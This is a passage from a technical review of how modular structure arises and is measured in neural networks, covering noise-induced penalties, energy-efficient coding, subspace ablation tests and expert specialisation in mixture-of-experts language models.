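During training, each hidden neuron's activity h receives random noise η with an average of zero and a variance of

⟨η²⟩ = σ²|h|^α,

where σ, the strength of the noise, is 0.1. If α is 0, the noise is the same at every level of activity. If α is 1, its variance is proportional to activity, as in a Poisson process, which roughly describes many biological neurons. If α is 2, the typical size of the noise is itself proportional to activity. A fourfold rise in activity therefore leaves the variance unchanged, quadruples it or multiplies it by 16.

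To count modules, Qian and colleagues compare the incoming weights of every pair of neurons in a layer, ignoring their signs. The similarity is 1 if two neurons draw on the layer below in the same proportions and 0 if they have no sources in common. These similarities form a table S. Dividing each row by its total, which is the job of the matrix D⁻¹, and subtracting the result from the identity matrix gives a graph Laplacian:

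L = I − D⁻¹S.

The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of unconnected groups. Suppose a layer has four neurons, two that receive only the first input and two that receive only the second. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which indicates two modules. If all four neurons receive both inputs equally, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which indicates one module. In trained networks the eigenvalues are only approximately 0 or 1, so the researchers look for the largest jump between neighbouring eigenvalues.

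The trained network had four clear modules, one for each function, when α was 1 or 2, and none when α was 0. A linear network stayed mixed with α at 2, but it also had no biases and only had to copy its inputs, so linearity may not be the reason.

### When mixing costs nothing

In a mixed network, signals from x₂ that reach the output y₁ have to cancel out, and noise makes the cancellation imperfect. This alone doesn't explain why modules form, because constant noise also disturbs cancellation but produced no modules. Calculating how much error the noise adds helps explain this result.

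Take a network with one hidden layer, and let W_kj be the weight from hidden neuron j to output k. The noise changes that output by Σⱼ W_kj ηⱼ. Since the noise averages zero and is independent in each neuron, the cross terms disappear when this sum is squared and averaged. The expected extra error is

ΔL = σ² Σⱼ |hⱼ|^α Σ_k W_kj².

Training with noise thus adds a penalty in which each neuron's activity, raised to the power α, is multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Qian and colleagues call this a weighted-activity penalty.

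If α is 0, the activity term is always 1, leaving an ordinary L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. Suppose two hidden neurons carry the signals a and b, and one output needs a while the other needs b. With one signal per neuron, the four weights are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. Rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes the neurons carry (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The outputs can still recover a and b, using four weights of 0.71 or −0.71, whose squares also add up to 2.

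The same is true of any other angle θ, because each neuron's outgoing weights become cos θ and sin θ, apart from their signs, and cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The L2 penalty therefore does not push gradient descent toward the separate arrangement. An L1 penalty on the same weights would rise from 2 to 2.83 at θ = 45°.

The table compares the weighted-activity penalty for the two arrangements, leaving out the constant σ².

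| Noise and signals | One signal per neuron | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, any signals | 2 | 2 |
| α = 1, a = 1 and b = 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| α = 1, a = 1 and b = 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| α = 2, any signals | a² + b² | a² + b² |

Mixing also adds no penalty when α is 2, which explains why the linear network stayed mixed. When α is 1, the arrangement with the smaller penalty depends on the data. Separate neurons have the smaller penalty if usually only one signal is active. Qian and colleagues confirmed this by training a linear network with Poisson-like noise on examples in which three of the four inputs were zero. The network developed modules, so nonlinear neurons are not always necessary.

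With nonlinear neurons, rotation can change what the network computes. The neurons in the main experiment pass positive values unchanged but shrink negative ones to a tenth of their size. The rotated signal (b − a)/√2 is negative whenever a exceeds b, so it would be distorted unless the network added a constant to keep it positive, and that constant would raise the neuron's activity and its penalty. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) makes the general point that requiring non-negative activity, or using any energy penalty other than L2, breaks the symmetry between rotated arrangements.

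Qian and colleagues have no exact formula for the nonlinear case. To test the penalty directly, they removed the noise and added the weighted-activity term for every layer to the training objective. This approach ignores how noise in one layer spreads to the next, but the four modules still appeared, both with α = 1 and with α = 2.

The penalty also allowed mixing where the task required it. In one variant, the network had to combine the second and third inputs before applying the functions, and the first layer had three modules while the later layers had four. In another, it had to combine the second and third results after applying the functions, and mixing occurred only in the last layer. The modules changed with the task, which is good evidence that they match its structure.

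### Does any regulariser produce modules?

On the four-function task, an L2 penalty produced no modules. This is a counterexample to the argument, sometimes made informally, that any regulariser makes a network modular because it penalises connections. An L1 penalty left so few connections that the method could not count modules reliably. A penalty on activity alone separated the functions but left some neurons permanently inactive. The weighted-activity penalty avoided this because it hardly affects a neuron with weak outgoing weights, so such a neuron can become active again.

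Results from image classifiers are less consistent. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured how cleanly an algorithm could divide a network's neurons into 12 groups with weak connections between them. They compared each network with copies that had the weights shuffled within each layer, to check whether the arrangement of the weights mattered or only their sizes. In feedforward networks, L1 and L2 penalties made the division cleaner in absolute terms but less clean relative to the shuffled copies. After the researchers pruned 90% of the weights, the penalties no longer made the division cleaner in absolute terms. In a small convolutional network without pruning, the L2 penalty improved both measures.

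Lange and colleagues predicted, from the same argument about rotation, that an L2 penalty would hardly affect modularity. They trained 270 classifiers of handwritten digits, grouped neurons that behaved similarly, and found instead that the L2 penalty raised the modularity score. One possible reason is that the argument concerns only the penalty. In a network of ReLU neurons, many rotated arrangements no longer compute the right answer, which leaves fewer arrangements for the penalty to act on.

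Dropout, which silences randomly chosen neurons during training, raised the score most, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to spread functions out and lower the score. It made neurons within a group behave so similarly that one could replace another. They point out that this redundancy has little to do with what people usually mean by a module.

But dropout can also separate functions. If it silences a neuron of activity h with probability p, the average squared disturbance is ph², which grows with activity in the same way as noise with α at 2. Qian and colleagues found that silencing 5% of neurons produced modular connections in their task. The digit classifiers can't show whether dropout helps modules match a task, because there is no agreed way to divide digit recognition into parts.

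### Strength, saturation and data

Stronger noise produced clearer modules but also larger errors, even when the researchers switched the noise off for testing. They chose a strength of 0.1 because it roughly balanced the two effects.

Even with the weighted-activity penalty, networks were less modular when they used tanh or sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off for large inputs. Qian and colleagues' approximate analysis suggests that the penalty influences the weights less where the output is flat. Yang and colleagues had also found fewer groups in tanh networks, and Driscoll and colleagues attributed this to negative activity. Negative activity can't be the whole explanation here, because sigmoid neurons never have negative outputs and the neurons that did form modules can.

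The most serious limit is the amount of data needed for modules to appear, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs, D. To discover that an output doesn't depend on some input, a network has to compare examples that are close together in all D dimensions. If the inputs range over a cube of side L, and "close" means within a smaller cube of side d, only a fraction (d/L)^D of the examples will fall inside the smaller cube. About βD of them have to do so, where β allows for imprecise estimates, so the total required is roughly

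N ≈ βD(L/d)^D.

If the smaller cube spans a fifth of each input's range, four inputs require about 2,500β examples and eight require about 3.1 million β examples. The penalty helps a network settle on the modular solution, but the data must still contain enough information to identify that solution. For this reason, Qian and colleagues also studied networks they had divided in advance.

### The energy cost of a mixed neuron

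In the four-function task the inputs were independent, so every combination of values could occur. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when some combinations are missing. They used no noise and looked for the arrangement that needs the least energy.

The theory assumes that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, and that this activity is never negative. A linear read-out must be able to recover every variable exactly. Under these constraints, the theory minimizes energy use, defined as the average squared activity plus an L2 penalty on the weights. For a given strength of coding, the weight penalty is lowest when different variables produce perpendicular patterns of activity. Giving each variable its own neurons is only one way to do this, so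 the weight penalty again doesn't favor it over the others, and the activity penalty determines whether the variables get separate neurons.

Consider two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, which both average zero and range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons can carry s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where 1 is the smallest constant that prevents negative activity. A mixed neuron can carry s₁ + s₂ + b. The average squared activities are

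separate: ⟨s₁²⟩ + ⟨s₂²⟩ + 1² + 1²

mixed: ⟨s₁²⟩ + ⟨s₂²⟩ + b².

Mixing saves energy only if b² is less than 2 (b below about 1.41). If the joint range of the variables is a full square, both can be −1 at the same time. The mixed neuron then needs b = 2, which makes b² equal to 4, so separate neurons use less energy.

Removing the corner of the square where both variables are very negative can make mixing use less energy than separate neurons. If the sum of the variables never falls below −1.2, b can be 1.2, and b² is only 1.44. A smaller cut that lets the sum fall to −1.6 would not be enough, because b² would be 2.56. One mixed neuron can't convey two variables by itself, but whenever b² is small enough, the network can save energy by moving a little of the coding from separate neurons to a mixed one.

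Cutting off a corner also shifts the averages and makes the variables correlated, which this simple comparison ignores. The exact condition takes both into account. First subtract each variable's average, and reverse its sign if its minimum is further from zero than its maximum. The cheapest arrangement is then fully separate if and only if

[min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)]² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

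for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. If even one pair violates the inequality, the cheapest arrangement includes mixed neurons. For uncorrelated variables that range from −1 to 1, the condition has a simple geometric form: the smallest convex shape that contains all the data must enclose a circle of radius 1. A full square does so, and a cut matters only if it reaches the circle.

Under this condition, the extremes of the data matter more than statistical independence. If the data include all four combinations of the two variables' extreme values, separate neurons incur the smallest penalty however strongly the variables are correlated. Béna and Goodman found that correlation between two digits prevented specialisation, but their method made unequal pairs rarer as it increased correlation. Dorrell and colleagues varied the correlation and the rarity of such pairs more independently.

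### Cutting corners in trained networks

The theory identifies the arrangement with the lowest penalty but not whether gradient descent will find it, and it covers only linear coding. Dorrell and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear networks too. In one task, a network received a nine-by-nine image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of the nine positions within that region it occupied. The network had 25 hidden ReLU neurons, and the training objective penalised squared activity and squared weights.

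When the data contained every combination of region and position, the hidden neurons divided into one group for each variable. Without the penalties and the restriction to non-negative activity, they stayed mixed. The researchers then changed the data in three ways:

- They removed combinations from one corner of the grid of regions and positions.
- They removed combinations along the diagonals, starting from the middle.
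- They repeated combinations along a diagonal, which made the variables correlated without removing anything.

The division remained when a single combination was removed from the corner, but removing more produced mixed neurons. The other two changes disrupted the division much less, even when the mutual information between the variables was the same. An autoencoder with three variables and a network trained on realistic images showed the same pattern, although the image network used a different method to restrict its activity.

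Experiments with recurrent networks gave a more surprising confirmation. A network had to produce two waves of different frequencies, cos(ω₁t) and cos(ω₂t). If one frequency is twice the other, the faster wave peaks whenever the slower one is at its minimum, so the two never reach −1 together, and the trained networks mixed the waves. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the networks kept them separate. They also separated the waves for ratios such as 3 to 2, for which Dorrell and colleagues have only a partial proof.

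The same idea may explain a disagreement between two experiments on grid cells, which are neurons that track an animal's position. In one experiment, rewards stayed in fixed places during each day, and the cells' firing patterns shifted toward them. The other experiment included periods with rewards at random places, so any combination of position and reward could occur, and the cells continued to represent position alone. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks on simulated versions of these tasks and found that the networks represented position and reward separately as long as some rooms had random rewards, but mixed them when every room had fixed ones.

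### Rare combinations and overlapping inputs

Taken literally, the condition gives one extremely rare example as much influence as a common one, because it assumes that the read-out recovers every variable exactly. Dorrell and colleagues tested a dataset with only the four corners of a square, one of which occurred 1% of the time. When errors were penalized heavily, the network represented all four corners correctly and used separate neurons for the variables. When errors were penalized less, it got the rare corner wrong and mixed the variables.

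If only the corners (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) occur, equally often, a mixed neuron can carry s₁ + s₂ without an added constant, and its average squared activity is 1.33. The pair of separate neurons with the least activity, 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₂, has a total of 2.67. So in practice, a combination has to be common enough, or mistakes on it serious enough, to justify the extra activity of separate neurons.

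The theory also assumes that the variables reach the network separately. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends it to inputs that are unknown linear mixtures of the variables. If two variables affect the inputs in overlapping ways, the L2 weight penalty is lower when the network's codes for them overlap too. This can make the network mix variables that it would otherwise separate. But the overlap that lowers the weight penalty can also be opposite to the one that would reduce activity, and then the penalty can lead the network to separate variables that it would otherwise mix. L2 weight penalties are therefore no longer neutral between separate and mixed codes when the parts of the task already overlap in the inputs.

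## Whether the verdict depends on how modules are measured

Rotating a neural code mixes the signals in individual neurons without losing any of them. A network can therefore look mixed when measured one neuron at a time, even if its computations are separate in combinations of neurons.

Suppose one neuron carries a + b and another carries b − a, where a and b are the signals for two tasks. If a is 1 and b is 3, the neurons' activities are 4 and 2. Half their difference gives a, and half their sum gives b. Silencing the first neuron changes the recovered values to −1 and 1, and silencing the second changes them to 2 and 2, so either lesion spoils both tasks. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis that depends only on a and another only on b. Setting the a axis to zero and rotating back leaves both neurons at 3, so the network still recovers b exactly.

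### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues developed this idea into a test. They freeze a trained network and learn a table of weights Q that converts its activity h into new coordinates, divided into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest].

The first two blocks are for tasks A and B, and the third holds everything else. The limits on Q define three levels of modularity:

- Unit: Q may only reorder the neurons, so each neuron belongs entirely to one block.
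- Orthogonal: Q may also rotate the axes, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- Linear: Q may also stretch and skew the axes, as long as the change is reversible and not too extreme.

Each level includes the one before. The last level, linear maps, is needed when two signals have overlapping activity patterns. If two neurons have activities 2a + b and a + 2b, the patterns for a and b are 37 degrees apart, so no rotation can put them on perpendicular axes, but a linear map can. For example, twice the first neuron's activity minus the second's is 3a, which no longer depends on b.

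For recurrent networks, the researchers train Q together with two simple read-outs, one that must perform task A from z_A alone and one that must perform task B from z_B alone. They then run the original network on new trials. At every time step they apply Q, set one block to zero, convert the result back into neural activity and let the network continue. The score is a double dissociation index,

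D = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the losses of accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations target, and c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the tasks they should spare.

One of their experiments shows how the index works. A network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour and has to report one of them, depending on the context. With linear maps, the average accuracies over ten networks were:

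| Block set to zero | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, so D is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because guessing is right half the time, the practical maximum is near 0.37. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave scores close to zero. The last row shows that both tasks also depend on activity outside their own blocks, so the separation is incomplete.

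### Modules that single neurons hide

The main test used networks trained on 11 of the tasks studied by Yang and colleagues, who had found clear groups of neurons in networks with the softplus activation function but not in those with tanh. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks with no obvious steps in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The activity of 74% of softplus neurons varied much more in one of these tasks than in the other, compared with 30% of tanh neurons.

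| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit scores come from assigning neurons by their variance. A learned reordering raised the tanh score only to 0.08. An answer counted as correct if it fell in the fifth of the circle centered on the target, so a network that guessed would still get about 20% right, which limits the index to roughly 0.8. The softplus networks were close to this limit, and the tanh networks reached more than half of it once the test allowed stretching and skewing. Driscoll and colleagues had predicted such hidden groups.

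The softplus score also drops from 0.73 with orthogonal maps to 0.70 with linear maps. Every rotation is a permitted linear map, so the best linear score cannot be lower than the best orthogonal one. Training therefore missed a better linear map.

Other pairs of tasks did not separate. When the second task added a delay or a distracting stimulus to the first, the best linear score was about 0.05 for softplus and nearly zero for tanh. One would expect this if the network uses the same comparison in both tasks.

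### What a double dissociation can prove

The practice of inferring modules from double dissociations comes from the study of brain damage. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes one patient who could read regular words and invented words perfectly but only 47% of irregular words. Another could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. A natural explanation is that the brain has separate modules for known words and for pronunciation rules.

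One patient can be better at task 1 and another at task 2 without any modules, because the two tasks may depend on the same resource in different ways. Suppose mild damage lowers the first patient's score by 10 points on task 1 and 30 on task 2, while severe damage lowers the second patient's by 80 and 50. Saha and colleagues' index rules this case out, because it subtracts the largest unintended loss (50 points) from the smallest intended loss (30 points) and replaces the negative result with zero.

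Other cases are harder to exclude. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network that linked the spelling, meaning and sound of words. Damage to one pathway mostly impaired abstract words and damage to another mostly impaired concrete words, but random damage to either pathway could produce either pattern. Bullinaria attributes part of this dispute to different uses of the word "modularity", but concedes that damage spread over a whole network can separate common irregular words from rare regular ones. The cognitive scientist Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot be a general rule for discovering modules.

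Saha and colleagues have an advantage over neuropsychologists because they can choose the lesion and repeat it on many trials. But they choose it by searching for one that separates two named tasks, and finding one does not rule out other, equally good ways to divide the network.

### Pictures and sentences

For image and language models, the researchers trained Q differently. They repainted each photograph in many artistic styles, then trained one block to give similar codes to pictures of the same scene and the other to give similar codes to pictures in the same style. In the test set, every picture had 99 others with the same scene and 99 with the same style. The researchers looked up each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted the matches.

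In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, reordering the neurons barely separated style from scene. Same-style neighbours were 1.1 times as common in the style block as in the scene block after reordering, 7.2 times as common with a rotation, and 16.1 times as common with a linear map. The corresponding ratios for same-scene neighbours were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other architectures behaved similarly, but ResNets separated the two properties poorly with all three methods.

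The language experiment compared grammar with meaning, using paraphrases of each sentence that had a different structure and counterparts that had the same grammatical template but different words. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reordering neurons did not separate grammar from meaning. A linear map separated them into a grammar block and a meaning block. The grammar block's advantage in finding the closest grammatical match was 0.95, where 0 means no advantage over the other block and 1 means the other block never succeeds. The meaning block's advantage in finding paraphrases was 0.79, although paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to find.

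Han and colleagues did find specialised neurons in larger language models, but they compared language with arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning. A model could have separate neurons for these broad domains and still mix grammar and meaning within its language neurons.

Retrieval is also a weaker test than ablation, because two kinds of information can be available separately without the model using them separately. In the motion-and-colour networks, for example, a single axis explained 77% of the variance in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the scene block from an image model to see whether it can still judge textures but no longer recognise objects. Until someone does this, the evidence for functional modules is stronger in the small recurrent networks than in the image and language models.

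### Separable or already separate?

A flexible enough map might create a division that the network does not have. To check for this, Saha and colleagues compared each learned map for motion and colour with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts in different directions. The learned maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In Swin-Base, shuffling the labels for scene and style also removed nearly all the separation.

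These controls show that the method cannot separate arbitrary labels. None of them uses an untrained network, so they do not show that training produced the separation. Motion and colour enter the network through different inputs, and scene and style are real properties of the pictures. Random weights could preserve some of these differences, whereas the method would fail to separate shuffled labels in any network. The retrieval test would be easy to repeat on an untrained image model. An untrained recurrent network already performs at about chance, so its accuracy cannot drop meaningfully, and the comparison would need a network with random internal weights and a trained output layer.

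Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, did test untrained networks. They trained maps between a network's activity and the steps of a chosen algorithm. They tested each map by replacing the activity that supposedly represented one step with activity from another input, then checking whether the output changed as the algorithm required. On a task of judging whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched, the most flexible nonlinear maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights. In language models, such maps matched an algorithm perfectly even before training. Linear maps improved gradually during training. These results favour the limit that Saha and colleagues placed on Q. However, Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy and might have learned part of the task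 themselves.

The training objective can exaggerate effects too. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied a common method that learns which part of a language model's activity to copy from one input to another. In a small model that judged film reviews, copying a single learned direction of the final state moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. The part looks powerful because the experiment leaves out the rest of the state, which normally opposes it. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess.

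While training Q on the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues repeatedly estimated how much accuracy each ablation would remove and kept the version of Q with the largest intended losses. So although their read-outs do not directly reward large effects, their scores describe the best separation the search found, not a typical one.

Ablation can also create activity that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example in which the output depends on two activities with weights of 1 and −1. If the two are always equal, they cancel, but changing only one would make it look important. Such exact balance is unlikely in practice, but setting a whole block to zero at every time step could disturb weaker balances.

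A more basic problem is that the researcher chooses which two functions to look for. The neurons that carry a + b and b − a look mixed to someone looking for a and b, but perfectly specialised to someone looking for the sum and the difference. Whenever linear read-outs can recover two different signals, some reversible linear map will put them on separate axes, though it may have to stretch some directions much more than others. Some of the maps for Swin-Base stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. A successful map therefore shows that the network's activity can be divided to match the task, but not that the network itself has parts that match it.

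### Groups found without naming the tasks

Other methods group neurons first and identify their functions afterwards. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) compared one such method, which places each neuron in exactly one module by grouping neurons whose activity rises and falls together, with principal component analysis, which describes the same activity as a few overall patterns to which every neuron contributes. On a decision task, the average activity of the modules had a correlation of 0.89 with the leading patterns. The two methods can thus capture much the same activity, even though only one assigns each neuron to a single module. However, lesions to different modules had different effects, which suggests that the boundaries were more than a convenient summary.

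Forcing each neuron into one group may hide real overlap. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) counted neurons shared by the groups for exactly two image classes and found that overlap between groups shrank during training. Lange and colleagues sometimes got a higher modularity score by letting neurons belong partly to several groups, although they assigned each neuron to a single group in their experiments.

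They also found that the result depends on how the similarity between neurons is measured. Upstream measures compare what activates the neurons, such as whether they respond to the same images. Downstream measures compare the neurons' effects on the output or the error. Two neurons that respond to the same curved stroke would be similar by an upstream measure, but if one favours the answer "3" and the other favours "8", they would not be similar by a downstream measure.

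Lange and colleagues applied four upstream and four downstream measures to 249 trained classifiers of handwritten digits. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but upstream and downstream measures agreed little. The downstream measures agreed with one another about as well in 500 untrained networks as they did after training, so their agreement is not evidence of learned modules. The upstream measures came to agree with one another only with training. Béna and Goodman's three measures of specialisation had all followed the same trend, but those measures did not have to find the boundaries between modules.

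Measuring modules by wiring can give yet another verdict. In the recurrent networks of *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, groups were more distinct in activity than in wiring. The weights reached a modularity Q of only 0.088, which by itself would suggest almost no modules. Without the mutual-information objective, Q was about zero.

### Which disagreements remain

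Measuring modules as subspaces resolves much of the disagreement about activation functions, because tanh networks can be what Johnston and Fusi called implicitly modular. A later version of that work, *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), reports that specialised neurons emerge for complex behaviour only when the input has few dimensions.

The same distinction affects how to interpret some results on noise and energy. Dorrell and colleagues required an exact linear read-out, so even the mixed codes in their theory are separable at the linear level. Weight masks can also miss modules that occupy subspaces, because they act on individual weights. Csordás and colleagues found adding and multiplying closely intertwined in an LSTM, but the LSTM uses tanh, and a search for subspaces might find a clearer division there.

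Rotation cannot fix collapse among built-in modules. Two rules may occupy separate subspaces inside the module in use, but the other module still does nothing. Rotating the hidden layer also leaves the result for Jarvis and colleagues' linear networks unchanged, because it does not alter how much the position markers influence the turns.

Better separation also doesn't show whether a network reuses a module. The network that learned one adder for a + b and another for c + d would score well on double dissociation, since removing either adder hardly affected the other sum. A network with a single shared adder would score badly, because removing it would ruin both sums. If the task is one operation used twice, the index would give the higher score to the network with separate adders, even though the shared adder matches the task's structure better.

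## Whether experts in large language models specialise by subject

The built-in modules described so far were mostly in small networks trained on tasks whose parts the researchers knew. Many large language models now also have built-in modules, but these models are trained on ordinary text, which has no agreed division into parts. An obvious guess is that the modules divide text by subject, with some handling medicine and others law.

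These models are mixtures of experts, a design that goes back to the competing experts of Jacobs and colleagues. Developers now use it mainly to save computation, by passing each word through only a small part of the network.

### How a layer chooses its experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many parallel feedforward networks, the experts. A router multiplies the hidden state x by a table of weights to get a score rᵢ for each expert, then converts the scores into probabilities:

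pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ).

Only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over those k experts.

For example, if k = 2 and four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the first two process the token. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token.

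Without further pressure, such a router can collapse, as routers did in the synthetic tests. Training therefore usually includes a load-balancing loss,

L_balance = n Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average probability. With four experts and one expert per token, perfectly even use gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. Sending every token to the same expert with certainty gives 4. Gradient descent lowers this loss by reducing the probabilities of busy experts.

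As in the synthetic tests, even use doesn't imply specialisation.

### The same few experts for every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization* (January 2026), Yan Wang, Yitao Xu and colleagues examined the models OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics and the humanities. For each domain, they averaged the routing probabilities and listed the top k experts in each layer.

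The lists were very similar. On average, 87% of the experts on at least one of two domains' lists were on both. For lists of eight, that means two domains typically shared seven or eight experts.

The researchers then looked for a "standing committee", a group of experts that ranked consistently high in more than 80% of the domains. In the layers they highlight, the committees had two to five members. Four of the 64 experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received 70.5% of the routing weight, but the committees in OLMoE received only 30 to 44%. Committee members tended to process words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms went to many different experts.

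Silencing the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers reported, and the model often gave no answer. However, Yan Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with silencing random experts or others used just as heavily.

A more serious limitation is that, by default, they recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in much the same way whatever the subject, so the last token may need the same processing in chemistry as in law. Four of the 64 experts took most of the weight at these tokens. Load balancing should prevent that across ordinary text, which suggests that these last tokens are unusual.

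### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Xi Wang, Soufiane Hayou and Eric Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, asked in April what produces specialisation in the first place. Their explanation starts from the fact that a router is a linear map. If P is its table of weights, two tokens with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ have scores that differ by P(hᵢ − hⱼ), and therefore

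‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖.

Tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores from the router. The researchers proved a tighter version of this bound and confirmed the pattern in five models. The reverse doesn't hold, because some differences between hidden states may not affect the scores, so very different tokens can go to the same experts. Specialisation therefore depends largely on how the rest of the network arranges its hidden states.

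At a coarse level, this arrangement reflects subject. When the researchers compared general web pages with mathematical texts, pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and so tended to use less similar experts.

The researchers took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems and recorded which experts each solution activated in three mixture-of-experts models. Different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to different problems. The way a solution was written therefore affected which experts it activated about as much as the problem did. But all the problems were in mathematics, so a network with dedicated mathematics experts could give the same result.

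Routing also changed as a model generated its answer. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model processed them. The active experts diverged once the model began to answer the question. An analysis of prompts alone, like the one that found standing committees, can miss this change.

Load balancing can discourage specialisation by subject. Xi Wang and colleagues write each hidden state in a batch as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all the tokens and ξᵢ differs between them. If μ raises the scores of some experts more than others, the router gives those experts higher probabilities for every token in the batch. To balance the load, the router has to give μ the same score for every expert, so μ has no effect on the routing probabilities.

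If a batch contains only medical documents, whatever marks the text as medical is part of μ, and the loss pushes the router to ignore it. This could explain an earlier finding that models lose their specialisation by topic when training balances the load over small batches. The proof uses a simplified loss and assumes small scores, so it supports this explanation but does not establish it for full-sized models.

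### Spices and computer code

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, October 2026) examined what each expert responds to using sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern.

For every expert in a layer, the researchers found the 20 features that did most to make the router choose it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one topic would have all its features in one cluster. If the features were distributed at random, the expected number of clusters would be

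50 × [1 − (49/50)²⁰] ≈ 16.6.

The average was 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Experts were therefore more coherent than chance but far from having a single topic. One expert responded both to instructions for a C compiler and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations are useful because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Han and colleagues had suggested that interference leads language models without experts to use separate neurons for different domains. In a mixture of experts, avoiding interference could instead lead unrelated topics to share an expert.

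The clustering test can miss experts that specialise in a broad subject. With 50 clusters, anatomy, medicines and hospitals might each have their own, so an expert devoted to medicine would not score 1. In a second test with broader categories, the researchers ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers and computer code, through gpt-oss-20b. Most experts received text from each source at or below its share of the whole, although a few received far more than that share from one source.

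### Preferences within mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found clearer divisions by looking at the neurons inside the experts. They scored each neuron by

I = ‖w‖ √Σ(pa)²,

where a is the neuron's activity on a token, p is the routing weight of its expert, w is the set of outgoing weights, and the sum runs over all the tokens in a sample. A neuron scores highly if it contributes strongly to its layer's output.

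One study ran text from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code through six models and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for different kinds and about 6% expected by chance.

Neurons important for only one kind of text were unevenly distributed among the experts. For a given kind, 13 to 23% of experts had significantly more than their share of these neurons, and together those experts held 66 to 83% of them. On new text, the router sent those experts a larger share of the tokens from their own kind of text than from other kinds, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

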